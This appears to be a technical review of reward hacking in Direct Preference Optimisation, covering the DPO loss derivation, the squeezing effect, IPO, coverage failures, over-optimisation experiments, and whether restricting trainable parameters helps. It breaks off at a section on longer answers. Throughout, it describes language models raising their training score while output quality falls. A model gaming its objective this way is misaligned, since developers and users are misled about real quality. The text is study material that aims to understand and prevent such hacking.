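# Reward hacking in Direct Preference Optimisation and whether restricting which parameters are trained reduces it

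## DPO, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what reward hacking means in each

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with the response a human rater preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers already used to turn text predictors into assistants. Both methods can lead to reward hacking, in which the training objective keeps improving while the responses get worse. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the reward is the score that training maximises. In RLHF, a separate model supplies that score. DPO has no such model, so it is less clear what reward hacking means there.

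### Preference pairs and the RLHF objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. π(y|x) denotes the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Training on preferences raises some of these probabilities and lowers others.

RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. They then sample pairs of answers from the result and ask raters to pick the better one, which gives a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l for each prompt. To turn these choices into a score they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring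 one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, raters prefer each one 50% of the time. If one response's reward is higher by one, raters still prefer the worse response about 27% of the time. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, use this figure to show how easily a response that appears only once or twice in the data can be mislabelled.

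The reward model is a network that developers train to estimate r. Its loss on each pair is −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the loss. The DPO derivation relies on this property.

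In the last stage the language model generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses from the trained model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty discourages this movement.

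### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

DPO starts from the same objective. Take a single prompt x, treat the reward r as given, and let π be any distribution over responses. Since the KL divergence is an average over the responses of π, both terms fit into one average, and a little algebra turns the objective into

−β · KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z(x), where π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

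The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities in π_r add up to one. Z(x) does not depend on π, so the objective is at its maximum when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π_r. The best model is therefore the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

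Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because the sum runs over every text that the model could write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another response to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Replacing π_r with the model in training, π, defines the implicit reward

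r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

and the DPO loss on a pair is −log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ). This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score.

The DPO loss depends on how the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Let β be 0.1, and suppose that training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The difference in implicit reward is then 0.1 × log 4, and the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss falls by the same amount if the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected response becomes an eighth as likely, because the ratio between the two changes is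 again four.

Standard DPO is supervised learning on a fixed dataset. The model generates no responses during training, so training takes less compute. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), RLHF keeps four models in memory and DPO keeps two. In online versions of DPO, developers sample new pairs of responses from the current model, have people or another model label them, and train again.

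Xiao and colleagues name Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 in their survey as examples of industrial use of DPO, but they still regard RLHF as essential for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning. The Llama 3 team modified the DPO loss by excluding special formatting tokens and adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The two models show that large developers released DPO-trained models in 2024. They are weak evidence about whether models released in 2025 and 2026 used DPO, either as the only preference stage or as a step before reinforcement learning.

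### Reward hacking with a reward model

The reward model's score is a proxy for what raters would prefer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* as a shift of probability towards outputs that score highly on the proxy while their true value falls. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with a better answer. With further optimisation, the model produces kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is unreliable.

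*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives examples from PPO training. One response is a nearly meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. Another discusses Caribbean travel at length but never provides the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user requested. Both are recognisable as failures because the score went up even though a reader can see that the answer is bad.

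*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes two common explanations for reward hacking in RLHF. The first is that RLHF constantly applies the reward model to new responses, and the model may give high scores to poor responses that are unlike anything in its training data. The second is misspecification, where the reward model has learned a spurious correlation, such as one between length and quality, and would favour the wrong behaviour even on familiar text.

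### Why the term is contested for DPO

The account of reward hacking in terms of new responses does not apply directly to DPO. Standard DPO does not score new responses during training, and its implicit reward is not an independent check because it is computed from the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call reward hacking "not well-defined" for DPO and related methods, although they still study it. *Direct Preference Optimization* had earlier left open how over-optimisation would appear in the new method.

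Rafailov and colleagues think reward hacking in DPO involves more than ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. They take the comparison seriously, because DPO amounts to fitting a reward function by supervised learning and deriving the model from it. But in their experiments, models often deteriorated before training had gone through the dataset once, which the repetition of examples cannot explain.

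Other researchers apply the term more readily. Rashidinejad and Tian define reward hacking as poor performance under the true reward caused by optimising an imperfect learned reward, and they count implicit rewards as learned rewards. Wang and colleagues likewise treat DPO as putting optimisation pressure on a proxy. A workable definition for both methods is that a model hacks its reward when it scores better on its training signal in ways that do not improve its outputs. For DPO, the signal is the loss, or equivalently the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. That margin can widen without the model's writing improving, as in the example above.

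### Three meanings of reward hacking in DPO

Within this broad definition, the literature on DPO uses "reward hacking" for three different observations.

Rafailov and colleagues use reward hacking in DPO to mean over-optimisation, in which output quality rises and then falls as the model's KL divergence from the reference model grows. They train models with different values of β and relate each model's KL divergence to its win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Earlier work on RLHF had also related quality to KL divergence, but measured quality by the score of a "gold" reward model. Both the rise and the fall are defined by overall quality, so the definition doesn't specify what the model does wrong.

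In a second usage, reward hacking means that DPO amplifies a fault in the preference data. For example, if raters tend to prefer longer answers, the chosen responses will be longer on average, and the model learns to write at length. Xiao and colleagues treat length exploitation as the prominent example of reward hacking in DPO. The fault can also come from whatever labels the pairs, such as a reward model. In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), DPO training on a reward model's labels makes Llama 3.1 8B more prone to stereotyped answers in a test of bias. The paper first uses the reward model only to select among several responses from the model before DPO training, and finds that this already promotes the unwanted behaviour, so the labels are at least part of the cause.

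Rashidinejad and Tian attribute reward hacking in DPO to chance. Preference datasets have poor coverage, meaning that many of the responses a model could produce appear rarely or never. A bad response that appears once may be marked as preferred by chance, and DPO then raises its probability. A good response may likewise be marked as rejected, and DPO then makes the model worse at something it did well before. Both errors come from having too few comparisons, not from an artefact in the data.

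The remaining usage concerns how the loss falls. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe reward hacking as excessive suppression of rejected responses. They argue that because a probability cannot exceed one, training has limited room to raise the probability of the chosen response and instead pushes that of the rejected one as low as possible. That limit seems a weak explanation for long answers, whose probabilities start out very small. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) offers a better explanation based on how the logarithm behaves. When a probability is already small, a further small reduction changes its logarithm a lot, so the rejected response can come to dominate the loss.

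*3D-Properties* (2024) describes how the likelihood of the rejected response drops much faster than the likelihood of the chosen one changes. Training then does little more than suppress responses, and eventually both likelihoods fall. Since the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, the lost probability goes to responses that appear in neither half of the data. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability and this shift to other text.

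Training is partly meant to make bad rejected responses less likely, so suppressing them is reward hacking only if the outputs fail to improve. Yang and colleagues claim that the outputs do fail to improve. They say that training suppresses every characteristic of the rejected responses, including the good ones, and that the model loses variety and fluency.

The three observations need not occur together. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that errors from poor coverage can do damage even when the model has diverged little from its starting point, where someone looking for over-optimisation would not expect it. Rafailov and colleagues find that penalising length does not remove the later decline in quality, and that the probability of chosen responses falls as the model improves, up to a point. Finding no reward hacking in one sense may therefore be little evidence about another. *Understanding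 the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no sign of reward hacking because scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness stay largely stable, but a model could keep those scores while becoming much more long-winded.

### Restricted training

The penalty in RLHF and the reference model in DPO both act on output probabilities. Neither limits which of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may change in order to produce them. Restricted training does. It covers any method that limits which weights may change or in which directions they may change, and it has several forms:

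- Frozen layers. A language model is a stack of layers, and developers can hold some of them fixed while the rest train.
- Masks over single weights. A mask marks individual weights throughout the network as trainable and blocks updates to all the others. The trainable weights form a subnetwork, which can be scattered across every layer.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, this means about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.
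- Removable modules. Training writes some of what it teaches into a separate set of weights, such as an adapter, which developers can later take out while the rest of the model stays in place.

Yang and colleagues also restrict changes in the neurons' directions by rotating all the neurons of a weight matrix together and rescaling each one, which keeps the angles between neurons as they were before DPO.

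Restricting which weights are trained may reduce reward hacking in DPO, or it may only reduce the resources needed for training. Yang and colleagues give a reason to expect a benefit. They believe that a model stores part of its knowledge in the angles between neurons and that DPO disturbs these angles, so a restriction that preserves the angles should also preserve the knowledge. Rafailov and colleagues give a reason to expect more reward hacking instead. They found that smaller models, and models under a tighter KL constraint, relied more heavily on simple features such as length, and they suggest limited capacity as the cause. If training fewer weights limits capacity in the same sense, it could push a model towards the simplest artefact in the data. This is an extrapolation, since they varied model size and the strength of the constraint, not the share of trainable weights.

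Frozen layers, masks and LoRA also leave the DPO loss function unchanged. Lowering the probability of a rejected response still reduces the loss, so a restriction helps only if it blocks harmful ways of lowering that probability and still allows useful ones. With removable modules, the model may instead learn the exploit, as long as the exploit ends up in weights that developers can delete.

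## Mathematical arguments that the DPO loss permits exploitation

The DPO loss on a training pair depends only on m, the margin between the two implicit rewards. Let u_w = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) be the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training, and let u_l be the same change for the rejected response. In this notation, the loss is

L = −log σ(m), where m = β(u_w − u_l)

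Two trained models can have the same DPO loss even if the chosen response has become less likely in one of them. For example, the chosen response's log-probability might rise by 10 and the rejected response's fall by 10 in the first model, while in the second they fall by 5 and 25. The difference between the changes is 20 in both models, so with β = 0.1 both have an implicit reward margin of 2 and a loss of about 0.127. These changes are modest for long texts. In a 200-token response, a fall of 5 makes each token about 2.5% less likely on average, although the whole response becomes 148 times less likely. In the second model, both responses lose probability, which must go to other responses, and the loss has no term for those.

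Over-optimisation is hard to detect from the loss alone, even on held-out pairs, because the held-out loss depends on the same difference. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes validation loss as a loose proxy for the quality of a model's output and an unreliable guide to when to stop training.

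### The gradient and the squeezing effect

Differentiating the loss with respect to the model's weights gives

∇L = −β σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Gradient descent moves the weights against ∇L, which favours a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor σ(−m) shrinks the gradient as the margin m grows, from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.12 at a margin of 2. It never reaches zero, so on a single pair the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. When β is small, the factor also shrinks more slowly as the two log ratios separate. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.1 only when they are 22 apart.

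The DPO loss gives the two log-probabilities equal weight, but a given change in probability has a larger effect on the logarithm when the probability is small. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, as might happen with one-word answers. Raising the chosen response's probability by 0.001 adds 0.005 to its logarithm. Lowering the rejected response's probability by 0.001 subtracts 0.105 from its logarithm, which widens the margin about 21 times as much. Lowering the probability of an unlikely rejected response is therefore often the easier way to reach a low loss.

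Where the probability goes next depends on the softmax, which turns a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens (logits) into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. When gradient descent lowers the log-probability of one token, it lowers that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase. The table shows one such step, with a step size of 1, on an invented distribution over four tokens.

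| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The step against D lowers D's probability by less than 0.01 but raises A's by 0.10, most of which comes from B and C. If a good answer would use B at this point, that answer becomes less likely, even though the step targeted only D. A step against A, which was already the most likely token, has a milder effect and raises the probability of all three alternatives.

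Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They offer it as an explanation of why even the desired responses become less likely when DPO runs for too long on responses that the model being trained did not generate. In a Bluesky thread, Ren (2025) adds that the squeezing is stronger the less likely the rejected response is, which is consistent with the table. This also suggests why pairs sampled from the current model may be safer, since they are less likely to include a response that the model gives a very low probability.

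The squeezing effect depends on the chosen and rejected responses differing. At the first token where they differ, the model computes one distribution for both, so the upward push on one token and the downward push on the other cancel out for every other logit. After that token, the model computes separate distributions because the preceding text differs, and nothing offsets the downward push in the distributions along the rejected response. The squeezing can then affect the chosen response through the weights that all these distributions share.

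*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but σ(−m) often does not shrink the gradient from the rejected response enough. The paper therefore attributes the problem to an unregulated gradient rather than an inherent flaw in preference optimisation. A modified loss might therefore help, but standard DPO regulates the gradient only through σ(−m).

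### Minima that favour unseen responses

The squeezing effect concerns the steps of training, while Rafailov and colleagues make a more general argument about where training could end. They define a vector v with one entry, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), for every possible combination of prompt and response. Each preference pair becomes a row with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying this row by v gives the difference u_w − u_l for the pair. The rows form a matrix Q, and the loss on the whole dataset depends on v only through Qv.

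If a vector u satisfies Qu = 0, adding it to v leaves the loss unchanged. These vectors make up the null space of Q, which is enormous because a dataset has thousands of pairs while the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if two conditions hold, the loss has infinitely many minima that give probability to responses outside the data. Some nonzero vector in the null space must involve only responses in the data, and every prompt must have at least one response that the data omit. The proof starts at a minimum and adds a null-space vector that lowers the probability of some response in the data. The probabilities may then no longer sum to one, so the proof adjusts the probabilities of the omitted responses until they do. This adjustment doesn't change the loss, because the omitted responses' columns in Q contain only zeros.

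Their example has one prompt and three responses. One comparison favours y₁ over y₂, another favours y₂ over y₁, and no comparison includes y₃. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The probability of y₃ can therefore approach 1 without increasing the loss.

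A single consistent preference pair meets the null-space condition, because lowering the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues regard this condition as the harder one to meet, and use contradictory preferences to meet it. The contradiction matters because it gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin. With consistent preferences, the loss approaches zero as the margin grows, whether the two responses together have 99% of the probability or 1%.

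The proposition shows that bad minima exist, but not that training reaches them. In the three-response example, if each response has its own logit and training starts from the reference model, the gradients of the two contradictory preferences cancel, so the model would not change and would not reach a bad minimum.

Rafailov and colleagues therefore also trained a small recurrent network, which reuses the same weights at every step. The network chose one of three actions at each step of a decision tree, as a stand-in for writing tokens. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred one of two paths, then applied DPO with that single preference. Both paths became less likely, and a substantial share of the probability went to paths outside the data. The same happened with two related losses. This shows that ordinary training can move probability to unseen responses, although a tree with one preference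 is much simpler than the setting of a language model.

### Near-certain preferences and the IPO loss

Another argument concerns pairs on which raters agree. In the Bradley-Terry model, if raters prefer y to y′ with probability p, the difference between the two rewards is log( p/(1−p) ). It is 1.4 when p is 80%, 4.6 when p is 99%, and infinite when p is 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examine what this does to the KL penalty. When there are only these two responses, the model that maximises the RLHF objective satisfies

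π(y) / π(y′) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ] · ( p/(1−p) )^(1/β)

The KL penalty weakens as p approaches 100%. When p is 100%, the right-hand side is infinite however large β is, so the penalty has no effect and the best model never produces y′.

Raters rarely agree completely, but small datasets make it look as if they do. If 80% of raters would prefer y, three comparisons will all favour y about half the time. A dataset that contains each pair once always shows a preference of 0% or 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three responses, with each pair compared once and one response beating both others. DPO put all the probability on the winner at every β they tried. When a response never wins, DPO pushes its probability to zero. The researchers expect this case to be much more common in real data, since many responses appear only once.

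To prevent this, they replace log( p/(1−p) ) in the objective with p itself, which cannot exceed one. The resulting method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has the following loss on a pair:

( u_w − u_l − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the IPO loss is zero when the difference in log ratios is 5 and rises beyond that. Both models in the worked example have a difference of 20, so their IPO loss is 225. IPO also restores the effect of β. If there are only two responses, equally likely at the start, and raters always prefer the same one, the best model under IPO produces it 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% of the time with β = 0.1, whereas DPO converges towards 100% in both cases.

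IPO still constrains only the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' changes in log-probability. If the target difference is 5, its loss is zero when the chosen response goes up by 2.5 and the rejected one goes down by 2.5, but also when they go down by 10 and 15. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection and concludes that IPO's KL penalty also fails when the data impose too few constraints. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in an appendix, where IPO's loss has infinitely many minima if one of three responses is left out of the data. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) claims that IPO resolves over-optimisation in DPO because its preferences are bounded. The bound stops the margin from growing without limit, but it does not determine the probability of unseen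 responses.

### Two types of reward hacking from poor coverage

Rashidinejad and Tian point out that the argument that assumes preferences are certain relies on unbounded rewards. In their own propositions, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a single unlucky comparison is enough to cause reward hacking.

The proofs use three responses to one prompt. Each response has its own parameter θ between 0 and 1 and a probability proportional to e^θ, so no response can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. Each of the N comparisons in the dataset is between responses 1 and 2 with probability 1 − 1/N, and between responses 1 and 3 with probability 1/N. Response 3 then appears exactly once with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. The proofs also make DPO's task easier by assuming that an oracle reveals the best parameters for responses 1 and 2, which leaves only θ₃ to learn.

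**Type I reward hacking** occurs when a poor response looks good by chance. Response 1 has a true reward of 1 and response 3 a true reward of 0, so response 3 wins its only comparison about 27% of the time. When it does, the part of the DPO loss that contains θ₃ falls as θ₃ rises, so the loss is lowest when θ₃ is at its maximum, 1. In one version of the proof, response 2 is also good and the reference model is already the best model that the parameters allow. DPO reduces its average reward from 0.84 to 0.67. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, in such cases, DPO falls more than 0.15 short of the best model with a probability of at least 10%, for any positive β and any N of at least 2. This can happen even when the best response appears in most of the data, or in every comparison, as it does here.

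**Type II reward hacking** occurs when a good response looks poor by chance. In this example, only response 3 has a reward of 1, and the reference model already favours it as strongly as the parameters allow. If response 3 loses its only comparison, DPO sets θ₃ to 0, which makes all three responses equally likely and lowers the average reward from 0.58 to 0.33. Even so, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.12. The proposition shows that the shortfall exceeds 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%, for any positive β and any N of at least 3.

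IPO fails in both settings, although the Type II result covers IPO only for β up to 1. Adding a term to DPO that raises the likelihood of chosen responses does not prevent Type II reward hacking either. Rashidinejad and Tian propose a remedy, POWER-DL, which changes the objective and gradually adjusts untrustworthy labels.

How well these results apply to a real training run depends on the run's length. The propositions describe the model that minimises the loss, but the unlucky comparison has a weight of only 1/N in that loss, so a short run on a large dataset might barely move θ₃. The results also depend on response 3 having its own parameter, since otherwise the many other comparisons could correct the mistake.

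### How exploitation differs in RLHF

RLHF is also vulnerable to these errors, because a reward model can learn from the same unlucky comparison. But RLHF samples responses during training, so the reward model and the KL penalty both act on whatever the language model has started to produce. A mistaken score can still make a bad response more common, but an accurate score makes it less common, and the KL penalty rises if the reference model would almost never have written that response.

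Standard DPO has no such check. Its loss does not penalise a bad response outside the data for becoming likely, so the model can come to produce such responses without any reward model scoring them highly.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, formalise this difference in a theorem about coverage. Global coverage means that the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most some constant C for every permitted model and every response. If this holds, and the implicit reward has an average squared error of at most ε on the reference model's responses, DPO falls short of the best model by at most a constant multiple of C√ε on the RLHF objective, computed with the true reward instead of the learned one.

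Without global coverage, there is no such guarantee. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, the third of which the reference model never produces. DPO's implicit reward is nearly accurate for the other two, too low by only √ε for each. With β = 0.1 and √ε = 0.01, those two responses each get about 90% of the probability they should have, and the remaining 10% goes to the third. Because the reference model gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

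The infinity comes from the KL penalty, and the response itself might be harmless. A language model with a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but global coverage is still unachievable in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at least one ten-token text has a reference probability of at most about 10^−47. If the permitted models include one that always writes that text, C is at least about 10^47, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

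RLHF needs less, provided that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The trained model's average score can then exceed the reference model's by at most 2R, and the reference model pays no KL penalty. A model that maximises the objective does at least as well as the reference model, so its penalty cannot exceed this gain, and

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

The reference model therefore only has to cover models within this divergence. Song and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form as DPO's, with a constant that is never larger than C and may be much smaller. They warn that this constant can still be very large, because a modest KL divergence allows an enormous probability ratio on a rare response.

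The result depends on the limit R, and RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model could give the third response an infinite score. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, which makes the limit realistic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that underfitting is another safeguard, because in practice a reward model trained on preferences that are certain returns finite scores where the ideal ones would be infinite. DPO loses this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) makes the same point and describes the reward model as an important source of regularisation.

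Barla and colleagues see less difference between RLHF and DPO, because both maximise an estimated reward as if it were exact. Both favour a response with a slightly higher estimated reward even when that estimate is far less certain. Methods that penalise uncertain estimates only need data that cover one good model well, whereas the guarantee for DPO needs data that cover every model it could learn. On this view, sampling and bounded rewards give RLHF an advantage, but neither makes it penalise uncertain estimates.

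### Separate parameters and shared weights

Most of these results treat responses as unrelated. In the null-space argument, every combination of prompt and response has its own entry in v, and Rashidinejad and Tian give every response its own θ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use one logit per response in their tests, and the third response in Song and colleagues' counterexample can change independently. Barla and colleagues prove their guarantee in a similar setting, with finite lists of prompts and responses. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the squeezing analysis simplifies differently, using an "Unconstrained Feature Model" that treats the network's final internal features as free variables instead of computing them with earlier layers.

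In a language model, all responses depend on the same weights. Training on one pair then changes the probabilities of other responses too, including those outside the data. Song and colleagues show with a small linear model that this can help. (The published example has its two reward weights in the wrong order, which makes the unseen response the worst one. The numbers below swap them.)

A fall in the chosen response's probability is not necessarily a fault, because DPO can cause one while improving the model. Suppose three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each logit is a weighted sum of the features, and the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. Raters compare only the first two responses and prefer the second 99% of the time. From these comparisons, DPO can learn a weight for the second feature that is 9 higher than the weight for the first, which implies that the third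 response is better still. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model produces the third response about 99% of the time. Both responses in the data have become less likely, but the model has improved because the third response has the highest true reward.

Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with comparisons among only 50 of them. DPO made the preferred responses less likely and correctly made the best response more likely, even though it was not in the data. They then removed the shared features and used 500 independent responses, half of them in the data. The average probability of the unseen responses rose, although the data contained no information about their quality.

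Shared weights do not guarantee a good outcome, though. If the third response in the linear example were terrible, the comparisons and the training would be the same, and the model would still produce it 99% of the time. The second feature could be length, in which case a model could extrapolate to answers longer than any in the data.

Restricted training ties the probabilities of different responses more closely together, because fewer weights must produce all the changes. It should therefore reduce the number of models that reach the same loss, but a simple count suggests that LoRA alone still leaves more than one. For small changes to the weights, a dataset of 60,000 pairs imposes at most 60,000 constraints, while rank-16 LoRA on one large weight matrix can have more than 120,000 trainable parameters. A much tighter restriction could leave only one model, but the choice of trainable weights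 would then help determine which unseen responses become more likely, and the DPO loss does not ensure that those responses are good.

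## Training experiments on over-optimisation, length and falling likelihoods

The mathematics shows that a model can get worse while its DPO loss falls, but not how often or how soon this happens in practice. Since 2024, researchers have looked for this decline by training language models with DPO and tracking output quality, output length and the probability of the chosen responses. Quality often peaks early and then declines. Outputs also tend to get longer and chosen responses less likely, but it is harder to say when those changes do harm.

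### Quality rises and then falls

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models. They first fine-tuned each model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it for one pass over about 92,000 pairs of summaries with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. The SLiC loss falls linearly as the margin grows and stays at zero once the margin reaches 1. They used seven values of β for each loss and model size, which produced models at many different KL divergences. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

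With all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point, and models that had moved further from the reference model did worse. The same pattern appeared within single training runs. When β was low, most runs reached their best win rate in the first quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at the batch size of 128. The learning rate took 150 updates to reach its full value, so these runs peaked at most about 30 updates after that.

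Larger models over-optimised less. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference model than the others did, and it showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. IPO also led to less over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC. It kept the KL divergence lower at a given β, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. This fits the argument that IPO's finite target for the margin keeps β effective.

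Rafailov and colleagues then fitted a formula that earlier researchers had found for RLHF:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R is the win rate instead of a gold reward model's score. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is not the coefficient in the DPO loss. As d grows, the logarithm shrinks the bracket, so R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall with d, but they don't favour this formula over the quadratic in d.

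With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so small differences between two models mean little. The evidence is that the same shape appeared across many runs. It also appeared when Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and SLiC to train Google's Gemma 2 2B on dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They didn't have the computing resources to test larger models.

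In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion (7B) and 35 billion (35B) parameters, on two preference datasets. One was UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses rated by an AI model. They measured quality by using a proprietary reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models. In the 7B runs on UltraFeedback, the models with very large gaps between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses tended to get worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the data. The 35B model behaved similarly on the other dataset.

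These 2024 results are from models that are now old, but at least one newer family of models shows a similar rise and fall in performance. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that performance peaked at different amounts of preference data for different kinds of task, and that training past the peak made it worse. No single stopping point is therefore best for every task, and the early peak in the Pythia runs is not a general rule. The *Olmo 3* experiment varied the amount of data rather than the KL divergence, so it is evidence for the rise and fall but not for the formula.

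### Training metrics miss the peak

The accuracy of the implicit reward is unlikely to help a developer detect the peak and stop there. This accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between it and the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The correlation disappeared among IPO models of the same size.

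The loss was no more informative, because a model trained with DPO can become better at telling the chosen summary from the rejected one without becoming better at writing summaries. Developers rely heavily on the loss in pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning, where a lower loss usually means a better model.

Shi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the model's next-token probabilities instead. They measured the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly among them. With DPO and IPO, entropy and answer quality both rose early in training. Entropy later fell, and its decline often began when quality started to drop.

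Their explanation is that the tokens of the chosen responses are initially more likely than the alternatives. As training lowers the probability of the chosen tokens, the distribution becomes more even. If training continues, the alternatives become more likely and begin to dominate, so entropy falls again. By then, the model favours tokens that are less relevant or make no sense.

The hinge loss, a version of SLiC with an extra term, behaved differently. Entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell. The model therefore sampled unlikely tokens more often, which can make it switch languages mid-answer. Developers would have to monitor both measures, which is easy because neither requires a judge. Shi and colleagues propose using them to decide when to stop training.

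### Longer answers

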